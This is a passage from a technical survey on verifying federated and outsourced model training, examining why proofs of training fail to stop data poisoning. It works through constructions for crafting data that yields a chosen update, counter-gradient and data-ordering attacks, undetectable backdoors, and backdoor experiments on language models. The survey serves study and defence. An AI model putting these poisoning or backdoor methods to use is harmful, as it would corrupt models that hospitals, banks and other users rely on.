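To find the step, each side has to repeat only 420 of the 8,000 steps, about 5%. Neither side can change what it claims to have computed between stages 4 and 5, because each checkpoint hash is a Merkle root computed from the hashes of the individual operations.

In the two-parameter example, a trainer that submits (5, 5) might agree with the challenger on everything up to and including the gradient (−2, −4). They would first differ on the new value of $w_1$. The contract would calculate 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2 and rule for the challenger.

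Unlike proof-of-learning, this procedure requires two honest runs to agree to the last digit. Ordinary training code does not guarantee this, because different graphics processors add numbers in different orders and the order can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Gensyn's RepOps library enforces the same order on every processor, but this sacrifices some parallel processing. RepOps increased the training time of a one-billion-parameter Llama language model by 67% on a large graphics processor and by 374% on a smaller one. So far it works only for training on a single processor.

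At least two parties also each have to do the whole training run. Arun and colleagues still estimate that the total computation is less than ten times that of training once without checks. On Ethereum, the contract would have to emulate floating-point arithmetic, which the platform lacks, and splitting a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces would take further rounds.

The result is certain to be correct only if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them submit wrong results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the one that remains.

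### When a deposit deters cheating

Let $G$ be what a client gains by cheating, $D$ its deposit, and $p$ the probability that cheating costs it the deposit. If it keeps the gain even when caught, it can expect to make $G - pD$, so the deposit deters cheating when

$$p \cdot D > G.$$

Suppose a client receives $50 per update and considers skipping the training. If an auditor checks one update in 20, the deposit must exceed $1,000. If the contract also withholds payment from a client that fails the check, a deposit over $950 is enough.

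The probability $p$ depends on what the client did and how often someone checks. An auditor who repeats 10 random steps out of 1,000 will expose a client that invented all of them. If the client falsified just one step, the auditor has a 1% chance of finding it, so the deposit would have to be more than 100 times the gain. In a dispute game, somebody must repeat the run and object. If challengers earn money only when they find an error, they have little reason to keep checking once cheating becomes rare, so $p$ falls.

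The gain may also come from outside the system. A fraudster who plants a backdoor in a fraud-detection model shared by several banks could make far more than any client would be willing to deposit.

The definition of detection matters even more. Re-execution detects only updates that do not follow from the recorded data by the agreed procedure. This test is objective, but a client that trains correctly on false records always passes it. That client's probability of detection, $p$, is zero, so no deposit is large enough to deter it.

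A statistical alarm might react to the effects of poisoned data, but it would sometimes penalise honest clients. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per round and a deposit of $1,000, an honest client would lose an average of $20 per round.

### Whoever repeats a step needs the data

In federated learning, the records are supposed to stay with the client, which makes every form of re-execution awkward. Jia and colleagues propose that a trainer with private data first publish only hashes and reveal the examples when a verifier asks for them. If each pass over the data has $S$ steps and there are $E$ passes, the verifier can expect to see this share of the dataset:

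$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

For example, a verifier might repeat 10 of the 100 training steps in each pass over the data. This takes a tenth of the computation, but the batches contain different examples in each pass, so the verifier sees 41% of the records after five passes and 88% after twenty. A hospital would have to show that share of its patient records to an outsider.

A dispute game exposes more data. In Verde, the referee has access to the training data, and every challenger trains on all of it. If the referee is a contract on a public blockchain, the inputs of any operation it recomputes also become public. In the first layer of a neural network, those inputs can be the training records themselves.

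If the client shares its data with nobody, nobody can repeat its training run and challenge the result, so its deposit is safe whatever it does. A federation of hospitals could appoint an auditor, such as a health regulator, with access to every hospital's records. The hospitals would have to trust the auditor with their patients' data, and the contract would have to rely on the auditor's verdicts.

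### Looking for backdoors by repeating the training

Two methods from 2025 repeat training to look for backdoors, and both require someone other than the trainer to have the data. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a data owner that rents cloud servers. The owner uploads its dataset and training instructions to a main server, which trains the model in short stretches. For randomly chosen stretches, the owner gives other servers the same task and compares the returned models. Honest servers' models are close together because they differ only through random variation. A server that also trains a backdoor into its model tends to return one that is farther from the honest models.

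When half the servers were malicious and each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It remained accurate with as few as three servers. By contrast, a server could evade Neural Cleanse, an established detector that examines the finished model, by training on the backdoored data with a smaller step size. The method assumes that the servers do not collude and that the malicious ones do not all plant the same backdoor.

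This setting assumes that the data owner is honest and the trainer might cheat, but in federated learning the data owner is the suspect. If a hospital were willing to upload its records, it could hire three cloud providers to train the same model and show a smart contract that their results agree. But if it uploads scans with false labels, all three will learn the false labels and their results will still agree.

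Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose *Pots*, short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor checks a language-model developer after each training step. The developer hands over the new parameters and the full training recipe, including the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint but retrains only the last layer or few layers. For a single step, this should give those layers the same values as full training, because their gradient depends on the model as it was before the step. A large difference from the developer's values suggests that the developer used another batch or trained for additional steps.

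The experiments used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and batches of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). In most models, checking the last layer alone revealed an undeclared backdoor when 10% of a batch was poisoned. In one Llama model, this check revealed the backdoor only at 50%, though checking a few more layers improved detection. The check took as little as a third of the time needed for a training step.

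Detecting poisoning in less than 10% of a batch could still matter, because with 10% poisoned, the trigger already made the models refuse 16% to 56% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. The method also needs the same hardware on both sides, and it does not suit LoRA, which leaves the last layer unchanged.

The auditor can catch a developer that trains on one batch and declares another. If the developer declares the poisoned batch, the numbers match, so the auditor could detect the poison only by reading the examples and recognising it.

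### Attestation

Protected hardware makes it possible to check training without giving an auditor the data. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can attest which code it is running. To do this, the processor computes a hash $m$ of the program, its configuration and its initial state. It then signs $m$ with a key that the manufacturer has certified:

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, u)$$

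The double bars mean the values are joined together. The nonce is a fresh number from the verifier that prevents a client from reusing an old statement. $u$ is optional data, such as a hash of the model update. The verifier checks the signature and compares $m$ with the hash of the agreed training program.

A contract could in principle make the same checks or rely on a service that makes them. Rizzini and colleagues warn that this evidence depends on infrastructure run by the hardware vendors and on certificates that change over time, which complicates later audits. Someone also has to review the code, since a correct hash shows only that the expected program was loaded. The hardware-based systems in their survey that check clients' training rely on a server or an auditor, and none sends its evidence to a smart contract.

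Three systems use the hardware in quite different ways. The costs here are the ones that Rizzini and colleagues list for verifying local training:

| System | Work in protected hardware | Client's cost | Checker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Recording the training on the client's device | 1.5 s | 5.4 ms |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Partly repeating the training on the server | Not applicable | 21.4 s |
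| VerifiableFL | Running the training and other tasks | 866 s | Not reported |

The models and machines differ, and the 866 seconds for VerifiableFL appear to include the training itself.

**Sentinel** keeps the training program in the ordinary part of the processor and puts only a recorder in the protected part. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, add instructions to the training code so that the recorder logs every jump and return. The dataset and settings become read-only before training begins. The recorder also checks that the parameters, gradients and error values change only in permitted ways; for example, only the optimiser may change the parameters. At the end, the protected hardware signs the record together with the update and the server's nonce, and the server compares the record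 with the expected course of the program.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, this made training 9% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The 1.5 seconds in the table are the time added to one pass over 128 small images with MobileNetV3, a compact image-recognition network. In simulations with 100 clients, no backdoor attack succeeded against Sentinel. However, all of these attacks interfered with the running program, either by redirecting it to a malicious optimiser or by replacing the honest update. If someone changes the labels before the program loads the data, the program runs normally and the read-only setting preserves the false labels.

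Sentinel depends on the protected part of the processor, the added recording instructions, and the privileged software that controls access to memory all working correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who break into military devices through software flaws. A client that owns the device and controls its operating system could be harder to stop.

**Li and colleagues** put the protected hardware in the server, so clients do not need any. The server repeats randomly chosen parts of a client's training and compares the result with the submitted update. It uses an SGX enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment, for the nonlinear operations and an ordinary graphics processor for the linear ones, such as large matrix multiplications. Checking VGG19, an image-recognition network, took 21.4 seconds.

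This also re-executes the training, so the client has to send its records to the server's hardware. An encrypted channel protects the records on their way to the enclave, but the client has to trust Intel's hardware to keep them secret on a machine that somebody else controls. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from this kind of hardware through side channels, such as the traces a computation leaves in a processor's shared memory caches.

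**VerifiableFL**, since renamed ExclaveFL, avoids depending on that secrecy. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *ExclaveFL* that a leak can undermine an attestation as well as privacy. Many systems attest a program when it starts and then trust everything that arrives over its encrypted connection. If a client extracts the connection's key from the protected memory, it can send any update, and the update will seem to come from the attested program.

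Guo and colleagues therefore propose an "exclave", in which the client can read everything but cannot change anything. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security chip. Each task in the training process runs in an exclave and produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. The tasks can include cleaning the data, training locally, adding noise for privacy, and averaging the updates.

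An auditor builds a graph of the entire training process by linking records wherever one task's output matches another's input. If a client skips adding the noise, the graph lacks the record for that step. If the client changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's Merkle root changes too. The auditor sees only hashes, so the data can stay private. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds and used 162 MB of storage.

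Guo and colleagues' system adds much less training time than the table suggests. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for ten rounds. Training took 8,659 seconds with their system and 8,387 seconds without it. The 866 seconds per round that Rizzini and colleagues list is the total training time with the system, and only about 27 of those seconds are extra. For the whole process, including communication, the system added 11%.

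The audit works even if all participants are malicious, but it requires trust in the chip manufacturer and assumes that nobody physically extracts the signing key. A true exclave would also need changes to AMD's proprietary firmware. The prototype uses a software substitute for the security chip. This substitute runs on the main processor and shares its caches with programs that the client controls, which gives an attacker a somewhat better chance of stealing the key.

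The graph can also show that a client cleaned its data. In one test, a program that removes toxic text took 257 seconds per client, and its record confirmed that training used the cleaned dataset. But such a program finds only what its developers designed it to find. Guo and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect poisoning that happens before training. If a hospital mislabels its scans before it prepares the dataset, every later task can still produce a valid record.

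## Why a valid proof does not fix the training data

A hospital that mislabels its scans passes every check described so far, because none of them tests where the records came from. Without a commitment, a proof of training establishes only that some dataset $D$ and some random choices $r$ lead to the submitted update. The client picks $D$, so it can train on the records it has or choose an update first and look for records that produce it, and the proof is valid either way. The proof excludes only updates that no dataset could produce, so its value against a malicious client depends on how many such updates exist, and for simple models there are almost none.

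### Who controls the data source

Heiss and colleagues concede in *Advancing Blockchain-based Federated Learning through Verifiable Off-chain Computations* that false data corrupts the local model whether or not the client proves that it trained correctly. They distinguish two cases, according to who controls the data source.

In the smartwatch prototype built by Heiss and colleagues, the client controls the source of the training data, because the watch and the workstation that trains the model belong to the same household. The household must supply a proof because it might tamper with the training, so there is no reason to trust its records either. Heiss and colleagues know of no practical solution to this case that avoids further trust assumptions.

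In the other case, a third party, such as a laboratory, supplies the records. Even if the laboratory is honest, the client can alter its records before training. A signature from the laboratory does not help by itself, because the contract would need the records to check it. Checking the signature inside the proof remedies this, but it requires a source that everyone trusts more than the client.

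Rizzini and colleagues state that poisoning remains possible even when a client has validly committed to its samples and proved that it trained on them. However, a client that registers its dataset on joining has to choose its false records before it has seen most of the models it will train. Without a commitment, it can wait until it has seen the current model.

If a client may choose its own data, a malicious gradient can satisfy a proof of training. The same survey argues that these proofs make model poisoning detectable because malicious gradients cannot satisfy them, but that is true only of gradients that no permitted dataset can produce.

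### Working backwards from the update

Take the two-parameter model again, with $w = (1, 0)$ and a step size of 0.1. Suppose the client wants to submit $(0, 0.5)$. An honest step on a single example adds $0.1\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x$ to the parameters, so they always move along the line of $x$. The client needs a change of $(-1, 0.5)$ and therefore invents an example with $x = (-1, 0.5)$. The current model predicts −1 for it. If the client sets the label to $y = 9$, the prediction is 10 too low, and the step becomes

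$$w' = (1, 0) + 0.1 \cdot 10 \cdot (-1, 0.5) = (0,\ 0.5).$$

All seven equations from the earlier example hold for these numbers, so the contract accepts the update. A client that made up the values $(0, 0.5)$ would submit the same update but could not prove it without finding an example that satisfies the equations.

Finding one takes no trial and error. For a wanted change $\Delta$, a step size $\eta$ and any nonzero number $c$, the example

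$$x = c\,\Delta, \qquad y = w \cdot x + \frac{1}{\eta c}$$

produces exactly that change. The freedom to choose $c$ matters once the developer adds equations that restrict the data. Suppose that labels may not exceed 3 in size, which excludes $y = 9$. The client sets $c = 2$ and gets $x = (-2, 1)$ and $y = 3$. The model predicts −2, which is 5 too low, and the step is $0.1 \cdot 5 \cdot (-2, 1) = (-1, 0.5)$, as before.

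If features also may not exceed 1 in size, the longest permitted $x$ in this direction is $(-1, 0.5)$. The largest permitted label is 3, so the prediction can be at most 4 too low, and one step in this direction reaches only $(0.6, 0.2)$. A second step on the same example reaches $(0.25, 0.375)$, and a third, with the label lowered to 2.4375, reaches $(0, 0.5)$. The limits slow the attack without changing its direction. Under Federated Averaging, all three steps can fit into a single round.

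The models with exact solutions are even easier to steer. In the linear regression that Rückel and colleagues prove, the client can take any suitable inputs $X$ and label them with the predictions of the model it wants, $Y = X w^*$, so that the exact solution is $w^*$, apart from rounding and any noise the system adds for privacy. In *Federify*, a client that wants healthy patients to have a mean resting pulse of 120 with a variance of 100 can report half of them at 110 and half at 130. These models are among those that take the least computation to prove, but a proof of training does little to limit which model a client can submit.

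### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

In a real federation, the other clients pull the model back in every round. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions an attacker can overcome this pull with data alone whenever it could do so by sending arbitrary gradients. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way at all.)

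They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ and a shared model $\rho$ links them. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2.$$

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its user's data. The second penalises personal models for being far from the shared one. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal models merge and the system approaches ordinary federated learning. In each round, a user reports the gradient of its penalty term, which shows how its personal model would shift $\rho$.

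A gradient attacker reports whatever vector it likes. A data poisoner fabricates a dataset and then follows the rules. The theorem states that for any target model, a gradient attack whose reports settle down to a fixed value can bring $\rho$ to the target if and only if, for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, some dataset brings $\rho$ to within $\varepsilon$ of it. The proof uses these assumptions:

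- Each user's loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest.
- The step size is constant, and the penalty is the squared distance or one of two related functions.
- Any honest user who supplies enough data obtains, with high probability, a personal model as close as desired to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning, after the standard notion of "probably approximately correct" learning.

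Honest users want the last assumption to hold because it guarantees that the system will learn from them if they contribute enough, but it gives dishonest users the same guarantee. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that personalised linear and logistic regression satisfy this assumption when the loss sums the errors on all records instead of averaging them, so that a large dataset can outweigh the penalty.

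In a one-parameter example of the construction, ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0.4. With the squared penalty, $\rho$ settles at the average of all the personal models. An eleventh user wants that average to be 0.

1. **Find the gradient.** The attacker compares two successive shared models and subtracts its own last contribution, which gives the combined pull of everyone else. It then reports the vector that should cancel this pull and move $\rho$ to the target. At $\rho = 0$ each honest user reports $-0.8\lambda$, so the attacker's report settles at $8\lambda$.
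2. **Find a model that would report it.** A personal model exerts this pull honestly if it equals the target minus the gradient divided by $2\lambda$. Here that is $0 - 8\lambda / 2\lambda = -4$. The average is then $(10 \cdot 0.4 - 4)/11 = 0$.
3. **Find data that would teach it.** The attacker invents inputs and labels them with the predictions of this model, for example $x = 1$ with $y = -4$ and $x = 2$ with $y = -8$. With enough of these records, honest training produces a personal model close to −4.

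The first stage, which Farhadkhani and colleagues call the counter-gradient attack, needs only the step sizes, the shared models and the target, not other users' data. The final dataset never changes, so a commitment does not prevent the attacker from using it. However, an attacker that must commit before training starts would have to estimate the other users' influence on the model in advance.

Farhadkhani and colleagues consider data poisoning harder to detect than a gradient attack because a malicious user can disclose their whole dataset and prove that they ran the expected computations. Where there is no clear ground truth, as in content moderation, the user can also insist that the data honestly reflect their views.

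### How much data the attack needs

In linear regression, an attacker can reach any target under the squared penalty with a single invented record. With $N$ users, the record's input grows in proportion to $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic outlier test could flag it. The attacker can avoid this by using on the order of $N^2$ records with inputs of ordinary size. Range limits therefore make the attack harder here too, because the attacker needs more records.

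For classification, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the construction on MNIST with ten honest users, who held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 read as 0. It fully achieved this with 2,000 invented images against 60,000 honest ones. It needed so few because it placed them close to the boundaries between digits, where each label is most informative. Some of these images had pixel values outside the valid range. An attack restricted to valid values worked equally well but needed many more images.

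The counter-gradient attack failed when the penalty was the distance instead of its square, because the unsquared distance limits any one user's influence. The equivalence still holds in that case, so an attacker can get as close to the target with poisoned data as with malicious gradients, but may not reach it.

Because of the equivalence, known impossibility results also apply to data poisoning. If $F$ of the $N$ users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average is less than $F/(N - F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With 10 malicious users out of 100, this factor is one ninth. An attacker can therefore move the model further when the honest users disagree more, even if every user proves that they trained correctly.

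The theorem does not cover a deep neural network as a whole. Swapping two neurons changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes, so no amount of data can determine one particular list. The theory applies if the federation keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only its last layer. The attacker then needs inputs that the fixed layers turn into particular internal values, and a generative model can sometimes produce such inputs.

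### Searching for images that imitate a gradient

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. An image classifier usually has far more parameters than that, so most conceivable gradients cannot be produced by any image. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests how closely an attacker can still imitate a harmful gradient.

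The attacker knows the current weights, as every federated client does, and has a sample of similar data. It computes the gradient it wants to send, then adjusts the pixels of invented images, within the valid range, until their gradient is as close as possible to the target. Researchers had developed this kind of search to reconstruct private training images from the gradients clients send. The attacker repeats the search for every batch and adds the resulting images to the honest data.

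The most effective version imitated the Little Is Enough attack, which shifts the average gradient by a chosen multiple of its normal variation. With ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging, poisoning 1% of each batch made training diverge in three out of four runs. Two other gradient attacks reduce accuracy to random guessing when the attacker can send gradients directly. When they were translated into images, poisoning 1% of each batch mostly just slowed training.

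The choice of optimiser made a large difference. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the gradients before each step. Crafted gradients making up 1% of the batch still reduced a network trained with Adam to about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Poisoned images did not do this even when they made up 20% of the batch. The best validation accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though the network took 17 to 34 passes over the data to reach it instead of 4. Tighter limits on the images, such as requiring each one to stay close to a real photograph, weakened the attack further.

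Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisoned data can do the same kinds of damage as crafted gradients, including making a model useless, but that it succeeds less often. Their attacker also computes new images for every batch, which a client in verified training could not do if it had to commit to a fixed dataset at the start. Without that commitment, the client could at least tailor its data to each round's model.

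Theoretical work supports the view that data poisoning is the weaker threat. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows that, for some data distributions, arbitrary updates can make generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, grow at a strictly worse rate than any data poisoning can. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which is about the models an attacker can reach.

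Attackers who can change only labels may be weaker still. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers label poisoning that causes only bounded disturbance. If the honest clients' data also differ enough, plain averaging is optimal, and rules designed to resist arbitrary updates can do worse. In the experiments, 10% of the participants poisoned their labels. A proof of training does not by itself limit clients to this weaker attack, because they can also invent the inputs.

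### Random choices and the order of the data

So far, the client has needed false records to do damage. It may be able to do so with true ones if it controls the random choices $r$, because the result of training depends on the order of the examples. If the two-parameter model starts at $(1, 0)$ again and trains on $x = (1, 2)$, $y = 3$ and then on $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 0$, its parameters end at $(1.08, 0.4)$. In the opposite order, they end at $(1.11, 0.42)$.

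The difference is small after two steps, but it can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, ranked genuine training images by how badly a model predicted them and supplied them in an unfavourable order. An image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 26% to 31% when the attacker rearranged individual images across batches. Those figures come from the first pass over the data, when the attacker was still collecting images, and afterwards accuracy was close to random guessing. Reordering only whole batches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 79% and had almost no effect on a news-classification task.

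The attacker can also plant a backdoor with genuine, correctly labelled images. The attacker puts a trigger pattern on some images, computes the gradient they would produce, and then searches for a batch of unaltered images with a similar gradient. When the attacker had access to the model, a large flag-like pattern triggered the chosen answer 91% of the time on average. The rate was over 99% after training on images that contained the pattern, and about 11% after normal training. A pattern of nine white lines reached only 34%. This attack has to repeat some images and leave out others, so a proof that the client used every record exactly once per pass would prevent it, but the client could still train on them in a harmful order.

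Shumailov and colleagues considered an intruder in the software or storage that feeds data to the training program, but a federated client runs that software itself. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. The block hash that Rückel and colleagues use to generate privacy noise could also seed the shuffling, but the client has to commit to its data before the seed is known. Otherwise, fixing $r$ achieves little, because the client can still change $D$, arranging its records so that the prescribed shuffle puts them in the order it wants.

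A fair shuffle also does not stop a client from inventing data. In the two-parameter example with both range limits, three identical records with $x = (-1, 0.5)$ and $y \approx 2.787$ also lead to $(0, 0.5)$, and shuffling has no effect because the records are identical.

Random choices can also hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a loan classifier that a bank has ordered from an outside company. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. They give two main constructions:

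- **A signature check.** The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an existing model. Someone who can only query the model cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. A company that had to prove its training could not add the check afterwards.
- **Tampered randomness.** The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers in a special way. Even someone with the complete model and the training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor, assuming that a certain mathematical problem on lattices is hard.

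The tampered-randomness construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes data through randomly chosen waves and fits a simple model to the result. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for small neural networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the attacker controls the random values from which the model starts. A federated client receives its starting model from the server or the contract, so the risk of this backdoor comes mainly from whoever creates the first shared model. These constructions do not show whether controlling batch order or privacy noise would give a client the same power.

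Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close the gap: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They add that verified training solves only the problem of outsourced computation, and that the problem becomes considerably harder if the outside company also contributes its expertise. A federated client contributes the data, which creates a comparable difficulty.

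### Can a poisoned backdoor stay secret?

Forcing an attacker to rely on poisoned data may make the backdoor easier to recover, as Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). The paper examines whether poisoned data can install a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out. The rule might be "the text contains these three phrases", and the model gives the attacker's chosen response whenever an input satisfies it.

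Suppose a training procedure installs the rule using a set of inputs, each labelled as triggering or not. The resulting model reacts correctly to new inputs, so the procedure has learned the rule. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

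Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed near chance, at about 50%, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. Attackers and defenders also had similar accuracy on three published backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

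The argument has several conditions:

- The defender can read the model's weights and sees everything that the model receives as input, and the model applies the trigger rule without help from an outside service.
- The defender has a representative sample of inputs, labelled as triggers or not, from the same distribution as the attacker's and at least as large.
- The rule affects training only through the labels. The attacker does not optimise individual inputs for the rule, tamper with the randomness or write anything into the weights directly.

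Members of a federation usually hold the finished model, so they can read its weights. Finding triggers is harder, because a federation that has never seen a stop sign with the attacker's sticker has no positive examples to learn from. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely trigger phrases. The examples it found were good enough when the rule required up to eight phrases, though with three or more the defender typically needed more examples. With ten phrases, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

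Verified training helps with part of the last condition. A proof of training stops the client from writing a backdoor straight into the weights, and a seed the client cannot influence stops it from tampering with the randomness. But the client still designs its own inputs, as in the example with $x = (-1, 0.5)$, and Kaneko's proof does not extend to inputs optimised for a secret rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to recover. Even where Kaneko's proof applies, it concerns only reconstructing the trigger rule, so the federation would still have to notice the backdoor and remove it.

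## What correct training on poisoned data achieves in experiments

Several research groups have measured how much damage a client can do by following the training procedure but changing its data. False labels rarely do much damage unless the attackers hold a large share of the examples they target. Backdoors can succeed with fewer attackers and barely reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Few of these experiments involve a proof of training, but a client that can change only its data is in much the same position as one whose training a contract verifies.

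### False labels

The simplest attack of this kind is label flipping. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), attackers could edit their own records but not the training code. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, five of which trained in each of 200 rounds. The attackers relabelled all their dog images as cats. The table shows the loss of recall for dogs, averaged over ten runs. Recall is the share of dog images in the test set that the final model recognises.

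| Attackers among 50 clients | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of recall for dogs (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

With 20 attackers, the final model recognised no dogs. Accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so someone who looked at overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

When the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and ended with roughly the same recall as an unpoisoned one. The last few rounds mattered most. If the final round included at least one attacker, recall for the targeted class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, than if it included none. With five attackers among 50 clients, a random draw of five includes at least one attacker 42% of the time.

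A client that has committed to one dataset cannot train on correct labels at first and switch to false ones near the end. It may still be able to join only in the late rounds, unless the contract requires regular participation.

### Backdoors from rare inputs

Poisoned data alone at first seemed too weak to plant a backdoor in a federated model, because the server averages the attacker's model with many honest ones. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites measurements of this dilution. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) avoided the dilution by choosing inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. If no honest client holds such an input, no honest update corrects its false label.

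| Task | Clients | Rare input and false label |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes as trucks |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records as ones |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan dress as an unrelated class |
| Mood of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | Praise for a Greek film director as negative |
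| Next word (Reddit) | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens with a negative ending |

In the version that alters data only, the attacker mixes these examples with ordinary ones and then trains like every other client. For the first task, the attacker used 196 photographs of planes, rotated to make 784 training images. Wang and colleagues report that their backdoors, including versions that also change the training, took hold when attackers made up 0.5% to 1% of all clients. Backdoors took hold more slowly when attackers participated less often, but even rare participation was enough if training went on long enough.

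The attack weakened when honest clients also held some of the rare examples with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong even when they held half of them. In a federation of hospitals, the only clinic that treats a rare disease would be well placed for such an attack, since no other member could contradict its labels. Larger networks were easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

More recent work automates the choice of data. *PCDM* (2026) describes attackers in wireless networks who cannot interfere with local training and use a generative model to build their poisoned datasets.

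### How much of the data the attackers hold

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested both kinds of attack on the same ten clients. The task was to recognise sketches from Quick, Draw!, an online drawing game. The model had already learned the task centrally, and the clients adjusted only the 12,810 parameters of its last layer over 50 rounds.

For label flipping, the attackers relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. For the backdoor, they added a white 32-pixel pattern to a corner of 20% of their images and labelled those images as doughnuts. In the table, label-flipping success is the share of test circles that the model classified as doughnuts, and backdoor success is the share of other sketches that it classified as doughnuts when they carried the pattern.

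| Attackers among 10 clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Success of label flipping | Ordinary accuracy | Share of all images with the pattern | Success of the backdoor | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
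| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

Label flipping worked better with three attackers than with five because the three happened to hold most of the circles. The five held only a fifth of them, so the honest clients' correct labels outweighed the false ones. The number of dishonest clients is therefore a poor guide to the risk from false labels. In a medical federation, for example, a single specialist hospital might hold most of the cases of one disease.

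The honest clients had no images with the pattern, so nothing in their data contradicted the backdoor. The backdoor's success rose steadily with the amount of poisoned data and was still rising after 50 rounds. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, even with ten attackers. The figures come from single runs. The model had also already trained on about 80% of the test images, which may have made the circles harder to flip.

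Training only the last layer also makes a proof more practical, because the client adjusts few parameters and can compute the output of the frozen layers once for each image. But if the proof starts from those stored outputs, 1,280 numbers per image, the client can invent the numbers without having an image that produces them. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover the frozen layers too.

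### What verified training takes away

A client that controls its own software can do more than choose its data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model and magnifies its change before submitting it. As Wang and colleagues describe the attack, a client with $n_a$ of the $n$ examples in a round submits

$$w + \frac{n}{n_a}(w_a - w),$$

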